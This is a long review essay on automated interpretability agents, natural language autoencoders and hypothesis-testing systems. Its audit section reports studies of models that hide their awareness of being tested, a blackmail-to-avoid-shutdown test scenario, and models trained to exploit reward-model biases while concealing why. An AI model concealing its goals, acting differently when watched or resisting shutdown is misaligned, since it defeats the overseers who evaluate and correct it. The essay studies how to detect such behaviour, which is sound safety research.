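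In four of the five circuits, groupings with higher silhouette scores clearly tended to agree more with the published groups. This rank correlation was strongest for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small (0.74, where 1 means both measures rank the groupings identically) and almost absent for the same task in Pythia (0.03).

Haklay and colleagues call the measure a proof of concept and suggest that researchers use it to choose among several runs of an agent without knowing the correct answer. But it checks only how the agent groups the heads. An agent that grouped them correctly but described them wrongly would get the same score as one that also described them correctly.

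### Circuits with known workings

Agents can't remember the explanation of a circuit if nobody has published one. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 84 very small language models. Other researchers had made these models by writing a short program, converting it into a network, and retraining the network until its weights looked like those of an ordinary trained model. One of these programs computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. One component marks each x, and another averages the marks. Because the programs are available, the role of each of the 163 components is known. Khan and colleagues left out two indirect-object tasks from the same collection in case the agents remembered the answer.

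The agent, HyVE, studied one component at a time. It observed the component, proposed a hypothesis, planned a test, and ran it. If the test refuted the hypothesis, the agent tried again. It saw the list of five possible roles only at the end, when it chose one for each component, so the list could not influence its hypotheses.

Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best at choosing a component's role and was right for 79% of components, while always choosing the most common role would have been right for 44%. The agents had more trouble describing in words what a component does in its particular task. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means partially correct, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best average, 0.59, and GPT-5.4 averaged 0.46. Two language models judged each description, and the researchers kept the lower score. On a sample, these scores agreed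 well with those of human judges.

The stronger models usually proposed hypotheses that fit their observations. More of the failures came later, when test plans were incomplete, code did not run, or hypotheses were never settled. GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest plans, but only 52% of its code executions were error-free, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Language models have improved since, and code that does not run is probably the easiest of these problems to fix. An incomplete plan is harder to notice because the code still runs and returns a number.

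Khan and colleagues also tested the agents on a circuit from an ordinary trained model, the one that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight of its ten components correctly, and GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and three partially. These results are better than those on the small models, but researchers published an analysis of this circuit in 2025, so memory or good guessing may have helped.

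### Searching 131,000 features

In all these studies, people told the agent which components to explain. In practice, a researcher often starts with a concept and looks for where the model represents it. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, September 2026) gave agents this task, using Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT and public SAEs with 131,072 features each. In each of 20 tasks, the agent received a concept, such as Portuguese text, tax filing or clinical symptom reports, and had to name the one feature that best represents it.

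The agents could send up to 64 texts of their own at a time to a probe tool. It returned either the features that responded most strongly or the activations of features that the agent had listed. Ten configurations of frontier models each did every task three times, without internet access. Tan and colleagues then compared the agent's choice with a reference feature on three scores:

- Rank shows how strongly the feature responds compared with all the others. The researchers sort the dictionary by activation on texts that express the concept. If the agent's feature comes at position *r* on average and the reference at position *r*₀, the score is 100 × 2*r*₀ / (*r* + *r*₀), so 100 means that they are level.
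- Activation shows whether the feature can tell the concept from similar things, such as Portuguese from an English sentence about Portugal. AUROC is the probability that a text with the concept activates the feature more than a text without it, and the score is 100 × (2 × AUROC − 1), with a minimum of 0.
- Steering shows whether strengthening the feature brings the concept into the model's answers. A judge model rates answers from 0 to 4 for how far they express the concept. The score is the gain over the better of two controls, the unmodified model and the model steered in a random direction, as a percentage of 4.

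The scores of five of the agents, averaged over tasks and runs, were:

| | Rank | Activation | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference features | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 | 57.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

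On activation, the best agents came close to the reference. A score of 92.9 means that a text with the concept activated the feature more strongly than a text without it about 96% of the time, compared with about 99% for the reference features. On steering, the best agent scored little more than half as high as the reference. A feature can respond reliably to a concept but have little effect on what the model writes, so a label that describes only the input can fail to predict the feature's effect on the output.

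Tan and colleagues treat the steering gap as a failure of the agents to validate causes. That is only partly fair, because the probe tool returned just activations and ranks, so the agents had to choose a feature for its causal effect without being able to steer the model and test it. The comparison also favours the reference features because the researchers checked most of them on the evaluation texts when choosing them, while the agents never saw those texts. The gap between agents and experts is therefore probably smaller than the table suggests, though nobody has measured by how much.

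The reference was also not always the best feature. For property listings, agents chose two features that scored 90 and 94 on steering, against 39 for the reference, but these also made the answers repetitive or incoherent about a third and half of the time, respectively. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol found a feature that separated the languages perfectly and steered slightly better than the reference, 88.8 to 85.0. It lost almost all its points on rank because its average position was 643, against 13 for the reference, though the importance of rank depends on what the feature is for.

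### Good runs and bad runs

The best runs included texts that could rule a candidate out. When Claude Opus 5 looked for a feature for cats, its leading candidate responded strongly to sentences about cats. It then tried some other phrases:

| Text | Leading candidate | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| "My cat sleeps on the windowsill" | 32.9 | 31.0 |
| "Copycat killer" | 44.0 | 1.3 |
| "Catalytic converter" | 24.5 | 0 |

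The leading candidate was detecting the letters "cat". Opus 5 rejected it and chose the alternative, which was the reference feature.

Some of the bad runs contained equally good tests, but the agent misread the results. In one Portuguese run, Opus 5 wrote matching passages in Portuguese, Spanish and English. The feature it chose had an activation of 3.8 on the Portuguese text and 4.5 on the English, so it responded more strongly to English. The run scored 13.9 overall. GLM-5.2, looking for a clinical-symptoms feature, tested its candidate on the history of a healthy accountant and got an activation of 70, which its report dismissed as negligible. When the researchers strengthened that feature and asked Gemma to introduce itself in two sentences, Gemma described a 32-year-old man with high blood pressure and diabetes.

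The amount of searching made little difference. Kimi K3, which had the highest overall score, used about 39 texts per task and tested 32 features. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 115 texts, and Gemini 3.8 Flash made the most test calls and finished sixth. Tan and colleagues conclude that rigorous testing determines success, and the individual cases support this better than the totals do. Opus 5 was much more thorough than Claude Sonnet 5. In 21 of its 60 runs, Sonnet 5 saw the reference feature in its search results but never tested it, compared with five runs for Opus 5. But Opus 5 tested the reference feature and then chose another one 27 times, compared with nine for Sonnet 5. They chose the reference almost equally often, 25 and 24 times, and their overall scores were nearly the same.

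The agents were also inconsistent: depending on the agent, only 20% to 55% of tasks ended with the same feature in all three runs. Keeping the best of three runs on each task would have raised Grok 4.6's steering score from 31.5 to 46.0, closing more than half of the gap to the reference. The higher score is somewhat inflated because the same test is used to choose the run and to score it. Still, it suggests that a researcher who can run an agent several times and steer with each result will do a good deal better than one who accepts the first answer.

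### Two loops on Gemma-2

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, combine search and explanation in one system for the Gemma-2 models. A supervising agent passes a request such as "find features selective for Spanish text" to one of two other agents. One of these, the finder, runs prompts from several groups through the target model and records how strongly each SAE feature responds. It clusters the prompts by these responses, then uses a statistical test to identify features that are much more active in one group than in the rest. A language model screens these candidates and keeps 0.2% to 4% of them.

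The explainer refines a feature's label by writing 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 that should not. A refined label beat the original for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the language model. These figures are less impressive than they look because the original competed with up to four refined labels. If all the labels were equally good, a refined one would still win up to 80% of the time.

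Besides language features, the finder found features for program code, mathematics and harmful content, and all of these responded more strongly to prompts from their category than to random prompts. This is weak evidence of what the features represent, because the finder had selected them for separating groups of prompts, and random prompts are easy to tell apart from Python code. A feature that detects the letters "cat" would pass the same test as a feature for cats. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando went further in one case, where a user asked for a feature connected with explosives. The finder compared hazardous prompts with matched harmless ones, and the system intervened on the model to test whether what it had found affected refusals.

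This system is easier to audit than an agent that improvises because much of its evidence comes from a fixed statistical procedure. It also logs every prompt, score and intervention.

### Which parts a person can check

The measurements are the easiest part to check, because anyone with the target model and the SAE can reproduce an activation of 4.5 on a given sentence. It is equally easy to see whether the code ran. Many errors in interpreting results are also easy to catch, since the agent's log contains both the numbers and the conclusion. A script that rejected any feature with a higher activation on a control than on the target would have stopped Opus 5's Portuguese answer. In the clinical example, someone has to notice that the accountant has no symptoms, but that takes a minute and no training in interpretability.

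There are too many logs to read them all, however. The SAEScientist archive holds 600 investigations with 4,873 probe calls and 49,407 texts, or about eight calls and 82 texts each. It makes more sense to test the final answers on evidence the agent did not see or choose. Steering can test a feature description this way, because it doesn't depend on how the agent found the feature. A description of a head in a circuit has no equally direct test. The swap measure tests only the grouping, and a judge that compares the description with a published one brings back the problem of memory.

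It is hardest to check whether the agent ran the right experiments. A reader of the Name Mover run can see that the agent tried other verbs, reversed the names and added a third person, which looks thorough. But the sentences don't separate the actor from the repeated name, and a reader will notice this only if they already have the rival explanation in mind. Confirmation bias like MAIA's is hard to detect for the same reason. The agent that proposes a hypothesis also designs the test and decides whether the hypothesis passed.

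HyVE offers a partial remedy by writing down, before each test, the prediction, the procedure, and the results that would support or refute the hypothesis. A person could read such a plan in a few minutes, before any result makes it look convincing, and object that the test could not refute the hypothesis or that another explanation would predict the same result. At that rate, one person could review plans for the 163 components in Khan and colleagues' benchmark in a day or two. The plans would not show which mechanisms the agent had overlooked.

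## Models that propose hypotheses in words

An interpretability agent needs an explanation before it can test one. Auditors who notice a model behaving oddly often start with a vague idea of the cause, and may never think of the right one. Several new tools suggest possible explanations. Some translate a model's activations into words, and one drafts research hypotheses from a topic.

The most developed translator is Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA). *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes NLAs trained on three Claude models. Like an SAE, an NLA compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a short English text instead of a list of active features.

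### From numbers to text and back

An NLA consists of two modified copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which an activation takes the place of a word and writes four or five short passages about that activation. The reconstructor receives only those passages and tries to reproduce the activation.

Training had two stages. In the first, the researchers cut texts off at random points and recorded the target model's activation on the last token. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries.

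The second stage uses no summaries. The verbalizer writes several descriptions *z* of the same activation *h*, and the reconstructor turns each into a guess, *R*(*z*). The verbalizer's reward is

reward = −‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

The verbalizer's reward is the negative squared distance between the real activation and the reconstructor's guess, so it learns to write descriptions that allow closer guesses. The reconstructor is trained at the same time to reduce its errors. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's wording close to the style it learned in the first stage.

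The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which compares the NLA's error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.70. The Claude NLAs typically started the second stage at 0.3 to 0.4 and finished it at 0.6 to 0.8.

The reward doesn't require the text to be readable. In early experiments without the first stage, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while their scores rose.

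### What good reconstruction leaves open

The reward doesn't require the text to be true, either. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) give the example of an explanation with two parts. One part lists apologetic words that triggered the activation, such as "unfortunately", and the other claims that the model has chosen to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the list of words. If the claim about bad news were replaced with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstructor's guess. Steering would distinguish the two claims, because they predict different effects on the output.

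*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this on one released NLA, using its reconstructor as the judge. In all 320 comparisons, the judge ranked the NLA's explanation of an activation above explanations of activations from other conversations. Denamganaï then altered a single claim in each explanation so that it no longer matched the conversation. The judge ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time over 35 cases, about one and a half standard errors above chance. A human reader would probably do worse, without the real activation to compare each version against. The test treated the NLA's original explanations as correct, but they contain errors, which may have made the comparison less clear.

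Reconstruction can also fail to reward true information. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an activation of length 1 that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The smallest average squared error that any guess of length 1 can achieve is 2 − 2‖*μ*‖, where *μ* is the average of the activations that fit the explanation. Without an explanation, the four directions average to zero and the error is 2. The explanation "left or right" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right also average to zero, so the error is still 2.

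Lek and colleagues also had a language model check explanations from Anthropic's four released NLAs for open models. One test asked it to pick the true continuation of a text from ten candidates after reading only the explanation. Another split the explanation into separate claims and compared them with the text:

| Target model | Right continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|
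| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The explanations contain a lot of information about the text, but most of their individual claims have no support in it. In an example from Lek and colleagues, the text gave the real name of a performer called Jonn Hart, and an NLA invented three different names. Some of the unsupported claims may be sound guesses about what the model predicted would come next, which can't be confirmed from the text.

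Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found the same problem in the Claude NLAs. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims were more often right when they concerned themes rather than details, and when they recurred on neighbouring tokens rather than appearing once. False claims remained about as common throughout training, but in the open models that Lek and colleagues retrained, they became more common as reconstruction improved.

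### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing the model. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian, and the NLA explanations referred to Russian at points in the prompt before the word "vodka". The model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five such transcripts, the explanations referred to the eventual language long before the model used it, and almost never to other foreign languages. The researchers suspected, and later found, that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language.

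In another case, the model correctly answered an arithmetic problem with 491 and ignored the result from a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to an output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the question. This supports the explanations of how the model got its answer, but showing its motive for not mentioning the conflicting result would require more evidence.

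The researchers also tested an explanation by editing it. When Opus 4.6 wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This check is less independent than the search of the training data because it uses the NLA's own reconstructor, but the result still depends on what the target model writes.

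Checking whether the model thought it was being tested was harder. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model can blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. In a run where Opus 4.6 declined, its written reasoning contained no suspicion, but an NLA explanation included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". To estimate how often the model suspected a test, the researchers sampled 50 random tokens from its responses in each transcript. They counted the model as aware if a grading model found signs of awareness in the explanation of any of those tokens.

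Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of awareness in 16% of runs on a test of destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned being tested. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% in ordinary use of Claude. The percentages depend heavily on the 50-token rule. A grader that wrongly flagged one explanation in a thousand would mark about 5% of transcripts as aware. The low figure for ordinary use suggests that such errors explain little of the difference, but 26% is still not an estimate of how often the model believed it was being tested.

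Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot observe a model's belief that it is being tested, so they checked whether the measure changed when that belief should change. The measure was generally higher on tests than in real use. It rose when they steered the model towards representations of being tested and fell when they steered it away. When Claude rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven tests. Šekrst and Geld object that an activation representing artificial wording or benchmark formatting would respond in the same way. Their objection is strong for the benchmarks, where some explanations just named the test.

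Other evidence suggests that Opus 4.6 recognises more tests than it mentions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests as tests, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Without being asked, it mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A question asked afterwards lets the model reconsider the whole conversation, so its answers do not show what it had recognised during the interaction.

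### A planted objective

The researchers also tested NLAs in an auditing game, where investigators must find a behaviour or objective that someone has deliberately trained into a model. The target, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, had been trained on documents about an invented Oxford study listing 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, the models that score a chatbot's answers during training. It had then learned to act on 47 of the biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why. Other researchers have since built collections of such models, including AuditBench.

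The investigator was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did not know about the published game. To win, it had to discover that the target knew it was exploiting the biases of reward models. According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the target's training data. Agents without an NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. A typical winning agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and found explanations linking the chocolate to known biases of reward models.

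That is a real gain on a hard task, but even the best of these agents failed in at least 85% of runs. The result also depended on the layer. An NLA trained deeper in the network picked up individual biases but not the idea of reward-model bias. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rubric from earlier work. The researchers had added credit for evidence from inside the model, which they thought the old rubric undervalued, and this change probably helped agents with NLAs most. When agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented study, simple searches worked well and the NLA added nothing. When they could search all of the target's training data, they did worse, but the NLA raised their win rate.

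### Questions, word lists and ordinary mistakes

An NLA describes an activation without being asked about a particular property, whereas an activation oracle needs a question. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them, such as what language a text is in. Their training combines question answering, yes-or-no classification and the prediction of nearby text. An oracle can test an idea directly, but somebody must have the idea first, and the question can suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question changed scores by up to 10%. Asked about a refusal to help bypass electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up story about memorable brand names. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle may also reconstruct the surrounding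 text from the activation and answer from that, as any reader of the text could.

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, describes an activation with a list of words instead of sentences. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in a network's output changes when each number in an earlier layer changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts and uses the average in place of the layers that follow. Multiplying an activation by this average gives a score for every word in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring words indicate what the model is representing. Some positions add a lot of noise to the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reduced this noise by averaging over groups of similar activations and mostly discarding the groups that gave poor results. Because the lens is a fixed linear calculation, it is less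 able than a language model to invent an explanation, but someone still has to work out how the words are connected.

Donnelly and colleagues tested both tools on a version of Qwen3.5-27B that they had trained to put a section sign (§) in its answer when it judged that it was being tested, and to leave any such judgement out of its reasoning. They tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. The oracles, 22 versions of the lens and ten simple classifiers did not consistently beat chance, although the model relied on obvious cues such as exam-style questions. Running an NLA on the same model would be a useful next step.

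Testing on planted behaviours may also make these tools look more useful than they are. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviour from ordinary conversations with open models. An agent received a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and had to predict whether the change would alter the behaviour. Oracles, NLAs and SAEs did not help agents from any of the three model families tested. The tools usually identified both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but when the change did alter the behaviour, only 0.6% of NLA outputs stated that the feature caused it. Three of the paper's four authors also worked on Anthropic's NLAs, which makes the negative result more convincing.

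### Mechanist

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that carries out whole studies instead of interpreting single activations. The system receives a topic, such as improving the safety of language models through interpretability. One agent proposes hypotheses after searching a database of about 13,000 studies of how AI models work and a larger database covering other sciences. A second agent turns the hypotheses into experiments using a library of 32 methods. A third checks that the results come from completed experiments and still hold when the data, method or model changes. If the results fail these checks, a fourth agent uses a review from another company's model to help decide whether to revise the hypothesis or the experiment.

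One of its studies examined how models distinguish facts from other people's beliefs. If a prompt says that James thinks the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, a model may answer Los Angeles even when asked where the final really is. In Pythia-1B, switching off one attention head cut accuracy on questions about what James believes from 0.86 to 0.34. Switching off three other heads cut accuracy on questions about the facts from 0.78 to 0.21 and raised accuracy on James's belief to 1.00. Mechanist called these belief heads. The results also fit a simpler hypothesis, that the first head copies a place name from the prompt and the other three favour what the model learned in training. Testing a prompt that mentions Los Angeles without attributing a belief to anyone would help distinguish the two hypotheses.

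Humans evaluated only part of Mechanist. It tried to reproduce claims from 16 papers without seeing the papers, and three human experts and two language models scored its attempts. The experts gave it 83% to 92% on four aspects of the work, about 9% to 13% more than Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. But the claims came from published research, so the test provides little evidence of how Mechanist handles a false hypothesis. A single language model, GPT-5.6-sol, scored the hypotheses Mechanist generated itself for novelty, impact and testability. There is therefore better evidence that Mechanist can carry out experiments than that it can generate good ideas.

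The write-up also contains an inconsistency that affects one of its main findings. Mechanist reported that a model trained on safe laboratory advice from an unsafe "teacher" model gave unsafe answers 48.6% of the time, up from 20.3% before training. The teacher is Qwen3.5-9B in the main text but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the appendix. This matters because the standard experiment starts teacher and student from the same model. Wang, Fang and colleagues recommend that people set the goals and the criteria for success.

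### When a proposal becomes a finding

A wrong proposal from these tools does little harm if someone tests it. If the guess about Anthropic's training data had been wrong, the researchers would have lost the time they spent searching. In an example from Karvonen and colleagues, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 answers. An agent suspected that the parameter names "max" and "min" were misleading the model and renamed them "a" and "b", and the error fell to 1 in 30. A full investigation of this kind, with 5 to 15 experiments, costs about $1 to $2. The agent's explanation became a finding about behaviour because the experiment could have refuted it, whatever the agent's reasons for suggesting it.

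Hypotheses from a tool that generates thousands of plausible sentences need stricter tests than a researcher's one well-considered idea. Suppose that 10 of 100 hypotheses are true, that every true one passes its test, and that 5% of the false ones also pass. Four or five false hypotheses then pass, so almost a third of the hypotheses that pass are false. If 20% of the false ones pass instead, 18 of them do, and most of the hypotheses that pass are false.

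The strict test is often unavailable for hidden beliefs and goals. Šekrst and Geld argue that Anthropic's advice to treat NLA output as a source of hypotheses works best for ordinary behaviour, where people need it least because they can check the behaviour in other ways. A production model has no planted objective to compare the output with. They argue that a sentence about such a model's beliefs remains a hypothesis however often it recurs.

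A lack of suspicious explanations is even weaker evidence. On the blackmail test, the NLA measure found awareness less often than the model openly stated it, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens mostly missed the passage containing that statement. An auditor reassured by the lack of such explanations would have been wrong about awareness that the model had stated in the transcript.

### Whether machine proposals narrow the search

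People who read a fluent explanation first may stop looking for others. None of these studies measured this, but they do show ways the proposals themselves are narrow. Claude Opus 4.5's summaries shaped the NLAs' first training stage, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces "unknown biases". Better reconstruction may not remove them. Lek and colleagues cite a study in which NLAs with different starting points reconstructed activations about equally well, but their explanations differed in plausibility. An NLA also reads only one layer, and may miss anything the model represents but cannot put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour.

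Wang, Fang and colleagues measured the variety of Mechanist's ideas by converting each hypothesis into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculating the average distance from the centre of the set. Many versions of one idea would score close to zero. Without the database of earlier studies, variety was lower and stopped growing sooner as the system produced more hypotheses. The database widens the search, but towards what the field has already published, and its blog posts come mainly from Anthropic and Goodfire. The study compared Mechanist with and without the database, but not with human researchers.

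The Russian replies are evidence on the other side, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say it is hard to imagine what question would have led them to the same observation. Machine proposals probably widen the search when people have no idea where to start, and are more likely to narrow it when people would have thought of several explanations themselves. Researchers can guard against narrowing the search by listing their own explanations before they read the machine's. Comparing that list with one written afterward would also show how much the machine's proposals had changed what they were willing to consider.

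## Human hypotheses tested by machines that look for counterexamples

One proposal for dividing interpretability research has people state the hypotheses and AI agents gather the evidence, especially the evidence against those hypotheses. The main arguments for it are that agents testing their own ideas are prone to confirmation bias and that counterexamples are easy to check. The person who wrote a hypothesis also knows what they meant by it, which helps in judging whether an odd result contradicts it.

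### How close published plans come

Barez's 2026 research agenda from the University of Oxford, *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, comes close to this arrangement. It imagines a family doctor who doubts an AI's diagnosis and asks why the model made it. The system reports that the model linked the patient's tiredness to iron deficiency, which is common in that age group. The doctor knows that this patient belongs to a group in which iron deficiency looks different, and says so. An agent turns the objection into a hypothesis about which components of the network hold the faulty assumption. It then finds those components, compares several ways of editing them, makes the change permanent and checks for side effects.

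Barez judges an explanation by whether it lets the expert catch a mistake. But the doctor only raises a medical doubt, and the agent forms the hypothesis about the network, so this is not the strict version in which only people propose hypotheses.

Another example in the agenda suggests that agents should also test the expert's beliefs. A patient has a cough and is out of breath after a long flight. The model diagnoses a lung infection, and the system reports that the model neglected jet lag, which Barez treats as the more probable explanation. But breathlessness after a long flight is a well-known warning sign of a blood clot in the lung, which is an emergency. If an agent strengthened the jet-lag features on request, it could make the model more dangerous for later patients. The agent doesn't look for evidence that the correction is wrong in either example.

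Sharkey and colleagues treat describing a component as forming a hypothesis, and validating that description as a separate step. They point out that a test can fail because the description is wrong or because the researchers divided the network into the wrong parts. A counterexample alone doesn't show which of these happened, but the person who wrote the hypothesis can help work it out.

### Making a mechanistic claim refutable

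Many claims in interpretability are too loose to refute. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel et al., 2025) usefully defines a claim as conditions *H* and a proposition *P*. The claim is true if every input *x* that meets *H* also satisfies *P*. A counterexample is an input *x*\* that meets *H* but does not satisfy *P*.

The hypothesis "this head copies names" is too vague to refute because it leaves out which sentences count and what the head must do in them. A refutable version would be "In any English sentence that contains exactly two names, the head's output raises the probability of the name it attends to most." One sentence in which the probability falls would disprove it. Hardly any component in a trained network behaves perfectly, so researchers usually need to add a frequency, such as "in at least 90% of such sentences".

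Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced causal scrubbing in 2022 to test hypotheses about a whole mechanism. The researcher writes down what each component is supposed to respond to, which implies that some inputs are interchangeable for that component. A program then replaces each component's activation with its activation on a randomly chosen input that should be interchangeable with the original. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform about as well as before.

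One claim is that certain heads in the indirect-object circuit pass on only whether the first or the second name is repeated. If so, their output should be interchangeable between "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and "When Alice and Tom went to the park, Alice handed a ball to", since both repeat the first name. The program replaces the heads' output on the first sentence with their output on the second. If the model then stops preferring "Mary", the heads must pass on something else as well, such as the name itself.

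The usual score is the share of performance that survives the replacements:

score = (scrubbed − random) / (original − random)

Suppose the original logit difference is 3.56, completely random replacements reduce it to 0, and the replacements that the hypothesis permits reduce it to 3.20. The score is then 0.90. But a hypothesis can score high by claiming very little. If it says that every detail of the input matters to every component, nothing is interchangeable, so the program changes nothing and the score is 1. Errors in different parts of the hypothesis can also cancel out in the average. A search for the worst case, like Wang and colleagues' greedy search, is more likely to expose them.

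A related approach uses statistical tests to estimate how surprising a result would be if the circuit were nothing special. In 2024, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues developed tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour depends on it, and whether it contains parts it doesn't need. They applied the tests to six circuits from the literature. Circuits that people had built into a model by hand passed, while those found in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees.

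One simple test compares the circuit with random sets of the same number of components. If 4 of 1,000 random sets of 26 heads reproduced GPT-2's behaviour as well as the published 26, the p-value would be about 0.005. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect. This test is fairly easy to pass, and a circuit can pass it even if its description is wrong.

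### Evidence that multiplies

An agent can run many such tests on one hypothesis, which raises the chance of a false positive. If it runs up to 20 independent tests of a false claim and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, it has a 64% chance of finding one. In *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a system to avoid this and named it POPPER, after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that science advances by trying to refute its claims. They designed it for hypotheses from both people and language models.

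POPPER takes a hypothesis in ordinary language, such as "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of Interleukin-2", and a tolerated error rate, α. One agent proposes an experiment to test something the hypothesis implies. It sees the names of the rows and columns in the available datasets but none of the data, so it can't choose a test based on how promising the result looks. Another model discards experiments that are not closely related to the hypothesis. A second agent writes and runs the code and reports a p-value.

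The system then converts the p-value, *p*, into an e-value, a number that is large when the evidence against "no effect" is strong:

*e* = κ × *p*^(κ − 1)

The constant κ lies between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.5, which fits Huang and colleagues' worked example, the formula becomes *e* = 0.5/√*p*. POPPER multiplies the e-values and accepts the hypothesis when the product reaches 1/α.

Here is an invented case from interpretability. A researcher claims that a head copies names, and the agents run three experiments with α = 0.05, so the threshold is 20:

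| Experiment | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the head off and see whether the right name becomes less likely | 0.04 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Check whether the head attends to names more than to other words | 0.098 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Replace the name and see whether the head's output follows | 0.0069 | 6 | 24 |

The first result would count as significant on its own under the usual 5% rule, but here it contributes a factor of only 2.5. After two experiments the product is 4, so the agents continue. The third experiment raises the product to 2.5 × 1.6 × 6 = 24, which passes the threshold of 20, so they stop.

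The threshold works because an e-value averages at most 1 when there is no effect. If each new e-value averages at most 1 whatever the earlier results were, the product does too. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 reaches 20 at most one time in 20. This holds even if the agents stop whenever they like, as long as they decide using only the results so far.

Unsuccessful experiments also count toward the running product of e-values. In the ZAP70 example, the first test had a p-value of 1.0, which gave an e-value of 0.5 and halved the product. The second had a p-value of 0.0088 and brought the product to 2.67. The third produced no p-value, and the fourth had a p-value of 0.00047. The three completed tests would give a product of about 61, but Huang and colleagues report 30.78, so the unfinished test seems to have counted as 0.5. This is a sensible precaution, because otherwise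 an agent could abandon experiments that were going badly without lowering the product.

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on biological and social-science data with α = 0.1. When they shuffled the datasets' columns to remove any real effect, POPPER wrongly accepted 8% to 10% of the hypotheses. It accepted 58% to 64% of true hypotheses. Nine biostatisticians and computational biologists did about as well on one set of hypotheses, but POPPER was 9.7 times faster. With so few experts, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference.

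The guarantee holds only if the experiments are relevant and the p-values are valid, and the mathematics can't ensure either. Without the model that screens experiments for relevance, the rate of false acceptances rose to 34% and 30% on the two genetics benchmarks. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, replaced the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate on one benchmark was 78%. The most common causes of failure were misread p-values (36%) and badly designed experiments (28%). Interpretability researchers would still have to inspect the experiments.

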